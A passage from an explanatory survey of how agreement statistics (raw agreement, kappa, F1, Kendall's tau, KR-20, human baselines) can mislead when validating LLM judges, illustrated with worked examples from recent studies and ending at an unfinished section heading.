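All five views rely at some point on a figure for how often a judge agrees with a person, a stronger model, an answer key or another judge. A judge with "85% agreement" can be one that passes nearly everything, or one that cannot separate the two systems its user wants to compare, though a reader will probably take the figure to mean that the judge is right about six times in seven.

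### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* is the largest comparison of judges so far. It covers 21 models from nine companies, which made about 541,000 judgments on three sets of response pairs in March and April 2026. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons labeled with human preferences. JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and the original RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs in which one response is known to be better. The table shows nine of the judges, with each one's rank among the 21 in brackets.

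| Judge | MT-Bench exact match | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) | 0.879 (5) |
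| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 (8) | 0.309 (18) | 0.745 (18) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 (18) | 0.289 (19) | 0.616 (21) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 0.376 (21) | 0.372 (16) | 0.798 (15) |

On MT-Bench, all 21 judges have a kappa between 0.376 and 0.511. On JudgeBench, their kappas run from 0.271 to 0.875, a range more than four times as wide. GPT-5.4's kappa on JudgeBench is about twice that of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but someone who validated judges only on MT-Bench would conclude that GPT-4o is as good a judge as GPT-5.4.

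### Chance and ties

Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people on 84.9% of the MT-Bench comparisons, but its kappa was only 0.511. The study calls this drop "kappa deflation" and attributes it to chance agreement. MT-Bench has three labels (A is better, B is better, tie), so chance agreement should be about one third. According to the study, this turns 80% to 85% agreement into a kappa near 0.48.

A kappa of 0.511 is inconsistent with 84.9% agreement on balanced labels. With three equally common labels, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78, and with two it gives 0.70. For 84.9% agreement to give a kappa of 0.511, chance agreement would have to be 69%. With two labels, that would require both raters to favor the same label, each choosing it about 81% of the time. The study describes its labels as balanced and says that this raises chance agreement, but balanced labels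 keep chance agreement low.

A more likely explanation is that the two figures cover different comparisons. The study computes exact match only on cases where the person preferred one response, which excludes ties. It does not state how it handles ties when computing kappa, but its description of the labels implies that it keeps them as a third label. If so, when a judge picks a winner where the person saw a tie, its kappa falls but its exact match is unaffected.

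Suppose people prefer A in 40 comparisons, prefer B in 40 and call 20 a tie. A judge never calls a tie, and it picks the people's winner in 34 of each 40. Excluding the ties, it agrees with people on 68 of 80 comparisons, which is 85% and a kappa of 0.70. Including the ties, the same verdicts agree with people on 68 of 100 comparisons. Chance agreement is now 40%, so kappa falls to (0.68 − 0.40) / 0.60, or 0.47.

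Correcting for chance also lowers the original GPT-4 figures in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. GPT-4's agreement falls from 85% to 0.70 without ties, where chance agreement is 50%, and from 66% to 0.49 with ties, where chance agreement is 33%.

The published scores allow a rough check across all 21 judges. If both labels are equally common, correcting for chance alone lowers a judge's score by the difference between its raw agreement and 100%.

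| Benchmark | Average exact match | Average gap between exact match and kappa | Gap that two-label chance explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 83.1% | 38.6 points | 16.9 points |
| JudgeBench | 79.1% | 23.7 points | 20.9 points |
| RewardBench | 91.2% | 10.2 points | 8.8 points |

Chance explains nearly all of the gap on the two benchmarks whose answer keys contain no ties, but less than half of it on MT-Bench. Ties could plausibly account for the rest, but the study does not report their share, so nobody can confirm this from the published numbers.

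A kappa of 0.51 is also better than it sounds, because the best judges match a person's vote at least as well as another person does. In the 2023 study, two people agreed 63% of the time with ties included, which is a kappa of about 0.45 by the same calculation. Because people's labels vary this much, the best judges' kappa could not rise much further, which may be one reason why the 21 scores are so close together.

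Refusals and "cannot tell" verdicts cause the same ambiguity as ties. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with 100 answers, where the person and the judge can each say "cannot tell" if they lack the information to decide. If the researcher drops every case in which either does so, agreement is 71.4% and kappa is 0.416. Counting "cannot tell" as a fail gives 70.0% and 0.394, and keeping it as a third label gives 60.0% and 0.370. All three methods are legitimate, but they measure different things. The first, for instance, measures agreement only on the cases that both decided.

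### Why judges change rank

Eleven of the 21 judges changed rank by at least four places from one benchmark to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth.

Some of this movement is noise. Neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differ by only about 0.007 in kappa on average. The standard error of each kappa would be about 0.015 even if all 2,391 comparisons were independent, and they are not fully independent because they come from just 80 questions. Llama's fifth place therefore means very little. Its low score on JudgeBench is more informative, since it picked the correct answer in 66.4% of pairs and guessing would give 50%.

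The benchmarks also test different abilities. A judge does well on MT-Bench by sharing people's preferences and on JudgeBench by noticing that an answer is wrong. A company could reasonably use Llama 3.3 70B to predict which of two holiday itineraries its customers will like, but not to grade chemistry homework, a limitation it could not have detected from a good MT-Bench score.

These rankings also depend on how the researchers ran the models. To keep the judges comparable, they switched off or tightly limited the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2. On JudgeBench it helps to solve the problem before judging, so these models would probably score higher in normal use. (The scores are not comparable with the earlier JudgeBench results for another reason. Tan and colleagues required the same correct verdict in both orders, while this study used a single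 verdict.)

### Repeatable verdicts, position and length

The researchers also gave 17 of the judges the same comparisons three to five times. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.992 between its runs on MT-Bench, but it also had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges. Swapping the two responses changed its verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench comparisons and 36.7% of JudgeBench pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also highly repeatable (0.988) and had strong position bias.

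The high repeatability is partly due to the researchers setting the models' temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from their output. At this setting, a judge repeats its wrong verdicts as consistently as its right ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as repeatable as Qwen, at 0.977, but it changed its verdict on only 3.5% of MT-Bench comparisons when the order of the answers was swapped. High repeatability is therefore not evidence for or against a judge's reliability.

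The study measured length bias by correlating the difference in length between two responses with the judge's verdict, and found very little, with all 21 correlations below 0.011. The researchers caution that they used only one prompt. The measure also does not control for quality. If the longer answers in MT-Bench are usually better, an unbiased judge should prefer them and show a clearly positive correlation, so a correlation near zero could even result from a bias towards short answers.

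A more direct test changes an answer's length but keeps its content. The 2023 study did this by taking 23 answers that contained a numbered list and adding a reworded copy of the list with nothing new in it. GPT-3.5 and the first Claude preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. Those models are obsolete, but the design still suits the question better than a plain correlation. In 2026, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* still found plenty of length bias in cheap judges.

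### When one label dominates

Chance correction can also make a useful judge look poor. Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of good replies and 90% of bad ones. The first two rows of the table show its results on two sets of 1,000 replies. The third row shows results for a program that passes every reply without reading it.

| | Both pass | Only the person passes | Only the judge passes | Both fail | Agreement | Kappa |
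|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, 50% of replies good | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Judge, 95% of replies good | 855 | 95 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 0.43 |
| Program, 95% of replies good | 950 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95% | 0 |

Ranking by agreement puts the program first, even though it catches no bad replies. Kappa corrects this, but it also falls from 0.80 to 0.43 for a judge whose error rates have not changed. When 95% of replies are good, two raters who mostly say "pass" will often agree by chance. This leaves little possible agreement beyond chance, and a few errors remove most of it. Statisticians have known this as the kappa paradox since at least 1990. Judges with kappas of 0.43 on one dataset and 0.80 on another may be equally good, so comparing them also requires both error rates for each judge.

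In an extreme case, RewardBench's standard loading program for judges that write out their verdicts always puts the better response first, so the correct label is "A" for every pair. Chance agreement then equals the judge's actual agreement, and kappa is zero however accurate the judge is. *Reliability without Validity* predicted values near zero for this reason, and reported kappas from 0.616 to 0.898 after shuffling the order within each pair.

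Pooling verdicts from several criteria can raise kappa. Rao and Callison-Burch imagine a rubric with an easy criterion that 80% of answers meet and a hard one that 5% meet. The judge's kappa is 0.9 on the first and 0.2 on the second, an average of 0.55. A single kappa computed from all the verdicts is between 0.85 and 0.9. The pooled figure is higher because it also credits the judge for passing answers more often on the easy criterion than on the hard one, which it could do without reading any of them.

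### Equal scores, opposite errors

Many studies summarise a judge's accept-or-reject verdicts with F1:

F1 = 2 × correct accepts / (2 × correct accepts + wrong accepts + wrong rejects)

F1 combines wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers, so it cannot show which kind of error a judge makes. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are good. A lenient judge accepts all 60 and also 20 of the bad ones, for an F1 of 120 / 140, or 0.857. A strict judge accepts 45 good answers and no bad ones, for an F1 of 90 / 105, also 0.857. The lenient judge reports a pass rate of 80% and the strict judge reports 45%, but the true rate is 60%.

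Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, found such a case in practice. They asked eight judges whether each of 624 claims from a long research report was supported by the web page it linked to. One claim, that a Taylor series is a finite sum, cited a calculus textbook that says the sum is infinite. Six models labelled every claim, and a person reviewed all the labels and settled the disagreements. The sources supported only 18.4% of the claims, because the researchers had planted many errors.

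The judges' F1 scores were too close to tell apart statistically, but two of the judges behaved very differently. The first two rows of the table come from the paper, and the last two are calculated from them.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.671 | 0.649 |
| Supported claims that the judge rejected | 18.3% | 47.0% |
| Unsupported claims that the judge accepted | about 14% | about 2% |
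| Share of all claims that the judge accepted | about 26% | about 12% |

Leung and colleagues consider judges whose verdicts serve as rewards for training another model. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the model being trained would be rewarded for some citations that do not support its claims. With GPT-OSS-120B, it would receive no reward for nearly half of its sound citations and might learn to cite less. The two judges' kappa scores, 0.580 and 0.590, are too close to show this difference.

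### Systems that are close in quality

In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 agreed with people less often when the two models being compared were closely matched. Developers usually compare closely matched models, because they want to know whether a slight change to the training recipe made the new version better than the last.

Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, measured how much this matters for rankings of whole systems. They used Kendall's tau to compare the rankings from popular automatic evaluators with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena, then recomputed tau using only pairs of systems with close scores on the evaluator. For most evaluators, "close" meant less than 2 points apart, about the size of the improvements recent papers had reported. For MT-Bench, which has a ten-point scale, it meant less than half a point.

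| Evaluator | Tau, all pairs | Tau, close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.869 | 0.196 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 | 0.319 |
| AlpacaEval 1.0 | 0.583 | −0.140 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.207 |
| MixEval | 0.808 | 0.384 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 0.076 |
| MT-Bench | 0.788 | 0.349 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.869 means that the evaluator and the human votes rank about 93% of pairs in the same order. A tau of 0.196 means about 60%, compared with 50% by chance. According to Xu and colleagues, more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimisation, a way of training models on comparisons between responses, reported only AlpacaEval results. Many of the small gains reported in those papers may not be real.

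The collapse could come from noise, so it does not show that the judges are especially weak at comparing similar systems. AlpacaEval uses 805 prompts, and the choice of prompts alone gives a win rate a standard error of roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points. Differences under 2 points would be unreliable even if the judge agreed with people every time. The human ranking also has errors, which matter most for systems that people rate about equally. More prompts would reduce the noise in the evaluator's scores but would not remove a judge's bias towards one system's style.

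The rankings date from May 2024 and the systems in them are obsolete, but the statistical problem is the same for newer systems. A developer can remedy it for any evaluator by computing tau on pairs of systems that differ by about as much as the improvement in question.

A benchmark can also lose information when its judge makes no mistakes. AlpacaEval compares every system with one fixed opponent. If that opponent beats two systems on every prompt, both score zero, although one may be much better than the other. Xu and colleagues tested this effect using only human votes. They used each of ten models in turn as the fixed opponent and ranked the others by their results against it. These rankings had a tau of only 0.40 to 0.58 with the full Chatbot Arena ranking. GPT-4-1106, the opponent that AlpacaEval 2.0 uses, gave the lowest tau.

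Researchers can miss all of this if they report only how well two rankings correlate. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which deals with search engines, recommends also reporting agreement on individual labels, because a judge that reproduces the current ranking may still misjudge a new system's results.

### Statistics that describe the responses

Correlations are lower among similar systems for a simple mathematical reason. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality of a response plus a random error. Write s for the standard deviation of quality across the responses and e for that of the error. The correlation between the judge's scores and true quality is then:

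r = s / √(s² + e²)

Suppose the error is half a point on a five-point scale. If the responses are spread evenly from 1 to 5, s is 1.41 and the correlation is 0.94. For more similar responses, the correlation drops to 0.71 when s is 0.5 and to 0.45 when s is 0.25, even though the judge's errors are the same size in all three cases. This effect, called range restriction, probably explains part of why the first Prometheus agreed with people much less closely on ordinary chatbot responses than on its developers' own test.

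Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, extends the point to statistics that researchers have recently borrowed from educational testing. One of them, KR-20, measures whether the items on a test hang together, so that students who get one right tend to get the others right. It attracts people who evaluate judges because it needs no human labels and only one run. The judge checks each response against a list of yes-or-no items, and the formula uses nothing but those verdicts:

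KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σ p(1 − p) / v)

K is the number of checklist items, p is the share of responses that meet a given item, and v is the variance of the total scores.

To test whether this describes the judge, Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims. Each answer contained a random selection of the claims, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. A similar-sounding sentence often replaced a missing claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts on 180 answers and was wrong on 4.72% of the checklist items. Nearly all its errors were false accepts. For example, it credited one answer about refrigerators with explaining the expansion valve, although the answer never mentioned a valve.

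KR-20 was 0.5223 for Claude's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. A judge that made no errors would therefore have scored about the same as Claude, so Claude's mediocre score isn't evidence that it is an unreliable judge.

KR-20 mainly reflects how much the answers differ. If every answer contains about half the claims, chosen at random, KR-20 is close to zero even for a perfect judge, because no answer is much better than another. It rises when some answers are thorough and others thin. In simulations with Claude's overall error rate, changing only the spread of the answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A judge that was wrong on 10% of items and another that was wrong on 20% both scored about 0.45, because the second graded a more varied set of answers.

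The values in the experiment were nearly identical partly by coincidence. Independent errors at Claude's rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but Claude's errors tended to occur in the same answers, which raised it again. This strengthens the argument, because a judge's mistakes can increase its apparent reliability.

Two more elaborate statistics had a similar problem. With a pass mark of six of the ten claims, Claude's pass-or-fail decisions were right for 90.0% of the answers. The dependability index, which some readers might mistake for a probability of being right, was 0.516. Livingston-Lewis accuracy, which estimates whether a pass would survive a different selection of checklist items, was 0.759. The figures for error-free verdicts were similar, at 0.541 and 0.750.

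The statistics are useful for sensible questions about the checklist and the answers, and Zhu does not claim they are faulty. But no statistic computed from one judge's verdicts under one prompt can separate the judge's contribution from that of the material. Separating them requires either correct labels or a deliberate change in the scoring conditions, such as rewording the instructions. This limit follows from standard mathematics, so it matters little that the experiment used one judge and artificial answers. The error rate is less reliable, because Claude's output was unusable for 30 answers, including every answer to two of the 15 questions.

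Zhu points out that Choi and colleagues treated a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic capability to judge, although their measure also depends on how much the responses vary.

Agreement between judges has a related weakness because it can come from shared instructions. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) reports that giving judges the same rubric structure can inflate their agreement even when they respond to surface features instead of quality.

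### What a sound report contains

Several of these papers end with recommendations that are largely compatible. *Reliability without Validity* recommends reporting kappa or alpha beside every percentage, testing with the responses in both orders, doing at least three repeated runs, and giving results from two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers. Rao and Callison-Burch also recommend that researchers report the full counts of each kind of agreement and error, how they treated ties and refusals, and the level at which they combined the results. Zhu recommends describing how varied the responses were and printing any reliability coefficient next to the value it would have if the verdicts were error-free.

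A report of an agreement score should also state the rating scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Taking all the tasks together, the models' average scores agreed best with the students' on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale, although both groups were highly consistent internally on all three. The best scale varied by task, so a team that changes its scale has to measure agreement again.

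The verdicts behind an agreement score are rarely independent. If 2,000 verdicts concern 80 questions, misunderstanding one question can cause 25 errors at once. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend estimating confidence intervals by resampling whole groups of related verdicts.

The short table below shows all of this for an imaginary judge that marks a support chatbot's replies as good or bad.

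| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Sample | 600 replies to separate customers, drawn at random from two current versions of the chatbot |
| Reference | Two trained annotators, with a third settling disagreements |
| Counts | Both pass 450; only people pass 30; only the judge passes 30; both fail 90 |
| Agreement with the settled labels | 90%; kappa 0.69 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.76) |
| Human baseline | Kappa 0.66 between the two annotators; 0.63 and 0.65 between the judge and each of them |
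| Missing verdicts | The judge gave no usable answer on 12 further replies |
| Results by criterion | Kappa 0.81 for wrong prices, 0.42 for rudeness |
| Repeated runs | The verdict changed on 3% of replies |
| Close comparisons | In 20 past pairs of versions whose human pass rates were within three points, the judge favoured the better one 11 times |

The counts show that this judge misses a quarter of the bad replies, which neither the 90% nor the 0.69 shows. On this sample, its false accepts and false rejects happen to cancel out, so its overall pass rate is correct, but the pass rate would be too high for a chatbot that gave more bad replies. The company could use the judge to look for wrong prices, but should not use it to choose between two versions of nearly equal quality, because 11 out of 20 is about what random guessing would get.

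## Whether human labels are a sound standard

A judge that disagrees with a human label isn't always wrong. A comment such as "nice one, genius" may be friendly or insulting, so a judge that labels it toxic and a rater who doesn't can both be reasonable. A rater may also accept a false date because the answer states it confidently, or approve a physics derivation without being able to follow it. An agreement score counts each of these conflicts against the judge, but the remedies differ. The ambiguous comment calls for a better question, the false date for a more careful check, and the derivation for a more qualified rater.

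### When several verdicts are reasonable

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2025) studies items for which a rater could defend more than one rating. This "rating indeterminacy" arises when an item lacks context or when the instructions leave a word such as "toxic" vague. Most rating tasks hide it by using forced choice, which makes raters pick a single answer. The alternative is to have raters select every answer that could reasonably apply.

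Suppose a website needs a judge to screen 100 comments. Fifty are harmless, 20 are clearly toxic, and 30 are ambiguous, like "nice one, genius". People accept both readings of those 30, but most choose "not toxic" when allowed only one answer, so that becomes the majority label. Judge A also accepts both readings but chooses "toxic" when allowed only one answer. Judge B accepts only the harmless reading of all 30 and also misses five of the clearly toxic comments.

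| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority's single choice | 70% | 95% |
| Correct decisions if the site hides anything that could be toxic | 100% | 65% |
| Correct decisions if the site hides only what is clearly toxic | 100% | 95% |

The last two rows use the judges' "select all that apply" answers. Judge A is better under either policy, but someone validating against the majority label would select judge B. The alternative annotator test would have the same problem here because it still relies on single choices, even though it uses individual labels.

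Collecting more votes doesn't help to tell whether raters disagree or find both answers reasonable. If two of ten raters vote "toxic", two may be sure that the comment is toxic and eight sure that it isn't. Or all ten may find both answers reasonable, and eight happened to pick "not toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that single choices cannot distinguish such cases unless the task has an option for every combination of reasonable answers, such as a "maybe" that raters must use whenever they find both answers reasonable.

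The missing information can be expressed as one number, β, the probability that a rater who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". For a yes-or-no question, it follows that:

share who would accept "toxic" = share who chose it + β × share who did not

If two of ten raters vote "toxic", the share who would accept that label is 20% if β is 0, 44% if β is 0.3 and 60% if β is 0.5. A site that hides comments when at least half of raters would accept "toxic" would keep this comment if β is 0 or 0.3 and hide it if β is 0.5.

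To test how much this matters, Guerdan and colleagues compared eight models, all now superseded, on 11 rating tasks. The models differed widely in how they resolved unclear cases. On the fluency of summaries, for example, estimates of β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. In a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of the eight by agreement with forced choices, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Against "select all" ratings, however, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about which comments to hide were 30% less consistent with people's.

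The 30% figure is the largest effect the researchers highlight. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers calculated what people would have selected under different values of β, using the range they had measured in the models, without asking the original raters. The experiments therefore assume that people resolve unclear cases as variably as models do, and show how badly forced choice can mislead if that is true.

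The remedies require fairly little work. A new task can include a clearly defined "maybe", or let raters select several answers. For an existing dataset, researchers can collect both single choices and multiple selections on a small sample and use them to estimate β. In the experiments, estimating β from 100 such items worked almost as well as having full information. If only single choices exist, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the judge's distribution of answers with the distribution of human votes instead of the majority label. Even this requires several votes per item, and according to *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025), most existing datasets have only one.

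### Comparing a judge with one more person

When raters disagree, no judge can match all of them, so a judge's score needs a human baseline. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* provides one for three benchmarks from software engineering. In the first, three people rated each of 1,163 short summaries of computer code from 1 to 5. In the second, six people rated 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to a change in a program, from 0 to 4. They gave one score for how well the message described the change and another for how well it explained the reason for it. In the third, nine students rated how readable 124 pieces of code were.

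Earlier studies had compared several models with these ratings and reported that the best judge was GPT-4-turbo for summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability. The researchers pooled the ratings of each item into a median. The usual method compares the judge's agreement with this median to people's agreement with one another. As in the study of emotional support, this favors the judge, because pooling removes noise. To avoid this, the researchers held out each rater in turn and measured that person's agreement with the median of the others. All figures in the table are Krippendorff's alpha.

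| What people rated | People with one another | Held-out person with the others' median | Judge with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy of summaries, Java | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Adequacy of summaries, Python | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Conciseness of summaries, Java | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Conciseness of summaries, Python | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Fluency of summaries, Java | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
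| Fluency of summaries, Python | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages, description of the change | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages, reason for the change | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Readability of code | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The judge is below the held-out person in all nine rows, and the gap is statistically significant in all but the last two. In those two rows, the usual comparison would have put the judge ahead of people.

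Newer judges did not close the gap. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two systems that combine several models' verdicts each agreed with the median better than the older judge did in at most four of the nine comparisons. The newer models used prompts that had worked best for the older ones, so they might do better with prompts chosen for them.

### An advantage created by selection

The researchers also sorted the items by how much the raters agreed. On the half of the commit messages whose reasons divided the raters most, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 with the median, while the raters had only 0.40 with one another. This gap does not show that GPT-4 is better than people at hard cases, because a held-out person reached 0.57 on the same messages, which is not significantly different from GPT-4's result. When three raters determined which messages were disputed and the other three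 supplied the scores, GPT-4's lead over the held-out person shrank to 0.03.

On disputed code summaries, the lead remained under the fairer comparison. GPT-4-turbo's alpha for adequacy was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while a held-out person's was close to zero. The researchers then repeated the analysis with one of the three human raters as the judge, calling a summary disputed if the other two disagreed. The human judge led by 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries.

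A person cannot be better than people in general, so the method of choosing the summaries must have produced the lead. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are equally good raters, and each gives a summary that deserves a 3 a score of 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. A researcher keeps only the summaries on which Ana and Ben are two points apart. Chloe's scores played no part in the selection, so she still gives 2, 3 or 4 equally often, and on average she differs from each of them by one point. She looks twice as good because the researcher selected cases in which Ana and Ben happened to err in opposite directions. A judge's scores also play no part in the selection, so it gets the same advantage.

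This selection effect puts the judge at a disadvantage where people agree. On commit messages that all six raters scored identically, human agreement is perfect by definition, so a judge can at best match it. When the researchers selected messages using only the other five raters' scores, the held-out rater's alpha fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for descriptions and 0.76 for reasons. GPT-4's alpha was still significantly lower on both. On the least disputed pieces of code, the same change roughly halved Mistral Large's shortfall, from 0.27 to 0.13, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. The overall figures in the table don't involve this selection, so they are the study's most reliable evidence.

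For teams that need a single number, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* proposes one that gives less weight to disputed items:

human-ceiling agreement = Σ w × (random distance − judge's distance) / Σ w × (random distance − human distance)

Each distance is the average number of points between a score and the individual human ratings, where the score comes from guessing, from the judge, or from one person compared with the others. The weight w is how much closer people are to one another than guesses are to them, or zero if they aren't closer. On a scale from 1 to 5 with all scores equally common, an item rated 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, and one rated 1, 3 and 5 has a weight of zero. A judge that guesses scores 0, and one that matches people as closely as they match each other scores 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.79 on descriptions of changes but −0.32, worse than guessing, on the conciseness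 of Java summaries.

A judge that scores below the human baseline predicts the panel's ratings less accurately than another panel member would. It may still evaluate code at least as well as that person, because the panel's members may share habits or mistakes that the judge does not.

### Reading the cause from the agreement

Low agreement among people can come from careless labelling as well as from ambiguous items. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026), a judge decided whether a chatbot had abandoned its position when a user challenged it with philosophical arguments. Two people labelled 30 replies. Their kappa with each other was 0.395, and the judge's kappa with them was between 0.405 and 0.469. Au and Noronha conclude that most of the error comes from ambiguous labels rather than from the judge. This is plausible because most conflicts involved neighbouring labels, such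 as "held its position" and "partly gave in", but one careless rater could produce the same figures. The sample is also so small that the human kappa has a 95% interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.73.

Disagreement among raters cannot explain every judge's low agreement with humans either. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people rated 300 answers from a very small model, each out of 100. They agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between any two people's scores, but two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the people's average. LLaMA's scores were also 23 points too high on average.

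Asking raters to explain their labels would help separate the causes of disagreement. If two raters interpreted the instructions differently, the question needs rewriting, but if one of them overlooked a sentence in the answer, that rater's label needs correcting.

### When raters make mistakes

Occasional careless labels do limited damage. Suppose a judge is right on a share a of yes-or-no items and the human labels are wrong on a share e. If their mistakes are unrelated, then:

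agreement = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 90% and a judge that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. Both scores understate the judges' accuracy, but the better judge still ranks first. Taking the majority label from three independent raters would reduce the labels' error rate from 10% to 2.8%.

Mistakes that raters share are more serious, because a majority vote does not remove them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, looked for such mistakes by giving models hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some answers and cautious in others. One group of crowdworkers marked specific errors in the answers, and another rated overall quality. The researchers carefully checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rates.

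The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They found more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. The researchers' labels are imperfect, but they suggest that tone misled the crowdworkers enough to reverse the comparison. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, though better answers may also sound more assertive.

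In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues compared overall quality scores with ten kinds of error. A refusal to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much less effect. An answer with false claims could therefore still get a good overall score.

Carelessness does not seem to explain these results. As a check, the researchers sometimes paired an answer with one written for a different request, and people rated the mismatched answer lower more than 97% of the time. But they also marked such answers as less factual, although they were instructed to judge facts independently of the request. They may have decided that an answer was bad and then found faults to match. People shared this bias even though their agreement on factual errors was 0.64 by a chance-corrected measure, which the researchers consider good.

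The models in that experiment are obsolete, but the experiment tested people, and a confident tone can presumably still mislead them. Trained reward models have similar faults, often giving more weight to length or to agreement with the user than to factual correctness. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, attributes these faults to raters' knowledge gaps, limited resources and cognitive biases. Judges trained on human ratings also inherit the raters' biases, according to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). Inherited biases make a judge less accurate but raise its agreement with those raters.

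### Correct, wrong and missing reference answers

A correct reference answer lets raters and judges check an answer's content instead of relying on its tone. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, each of which took about an hour to write and check. The researchers added mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, and six models answered both sets. Three people, who could see the reference answers, then labelled each of the 1,200 model answers correct, incorrect or uncertain. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the three reached no clear verdict.

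GPT-4 had written the existing reference answers for the MT-Bench questions. The researchers reviewed 40 and found a wrong result or invalid reasoning in 15, which they rewrote before using them.

Five models then judged the answers using different types of reference. The table shows their kappa with the human labels on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, so the researchers could also use GPT-4o's answers as references.

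| Reference given to the judge | All these questions | Questions the judge could answer itself | Questions it could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Without a reference, the judges were much worse on questions they could not answer themselves. A wrong reference hardly affected results on those questions, but it cut kappa from 0.56 to 0.22 on questions the judges could answer. The judges evidently followed the reference even when they could have answered correctly themselves. A reference taken from a different question gave about the same overall result as no reference (0.50).

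A judge can also write its own reference answer. When GPT-4o did this while comparing pairs of answers, its kappa was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others. A correct human reference mattered more than the judge's size, since the small Qwen 2.5 7B could give better verdicts with one than GPT-4o could without one.

These results support human references, but the comparison favours them somewhat because the people who labelled the answers had read the same references as the judges. If a reference contained an undetected mistake, the people and the judge would probably both mark a correct answer wrong, and kappa would rise. The professionals' checks make this less likely, but if it happened, it could not be detected from the agreement figures.

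### When the answers are beyond the raters

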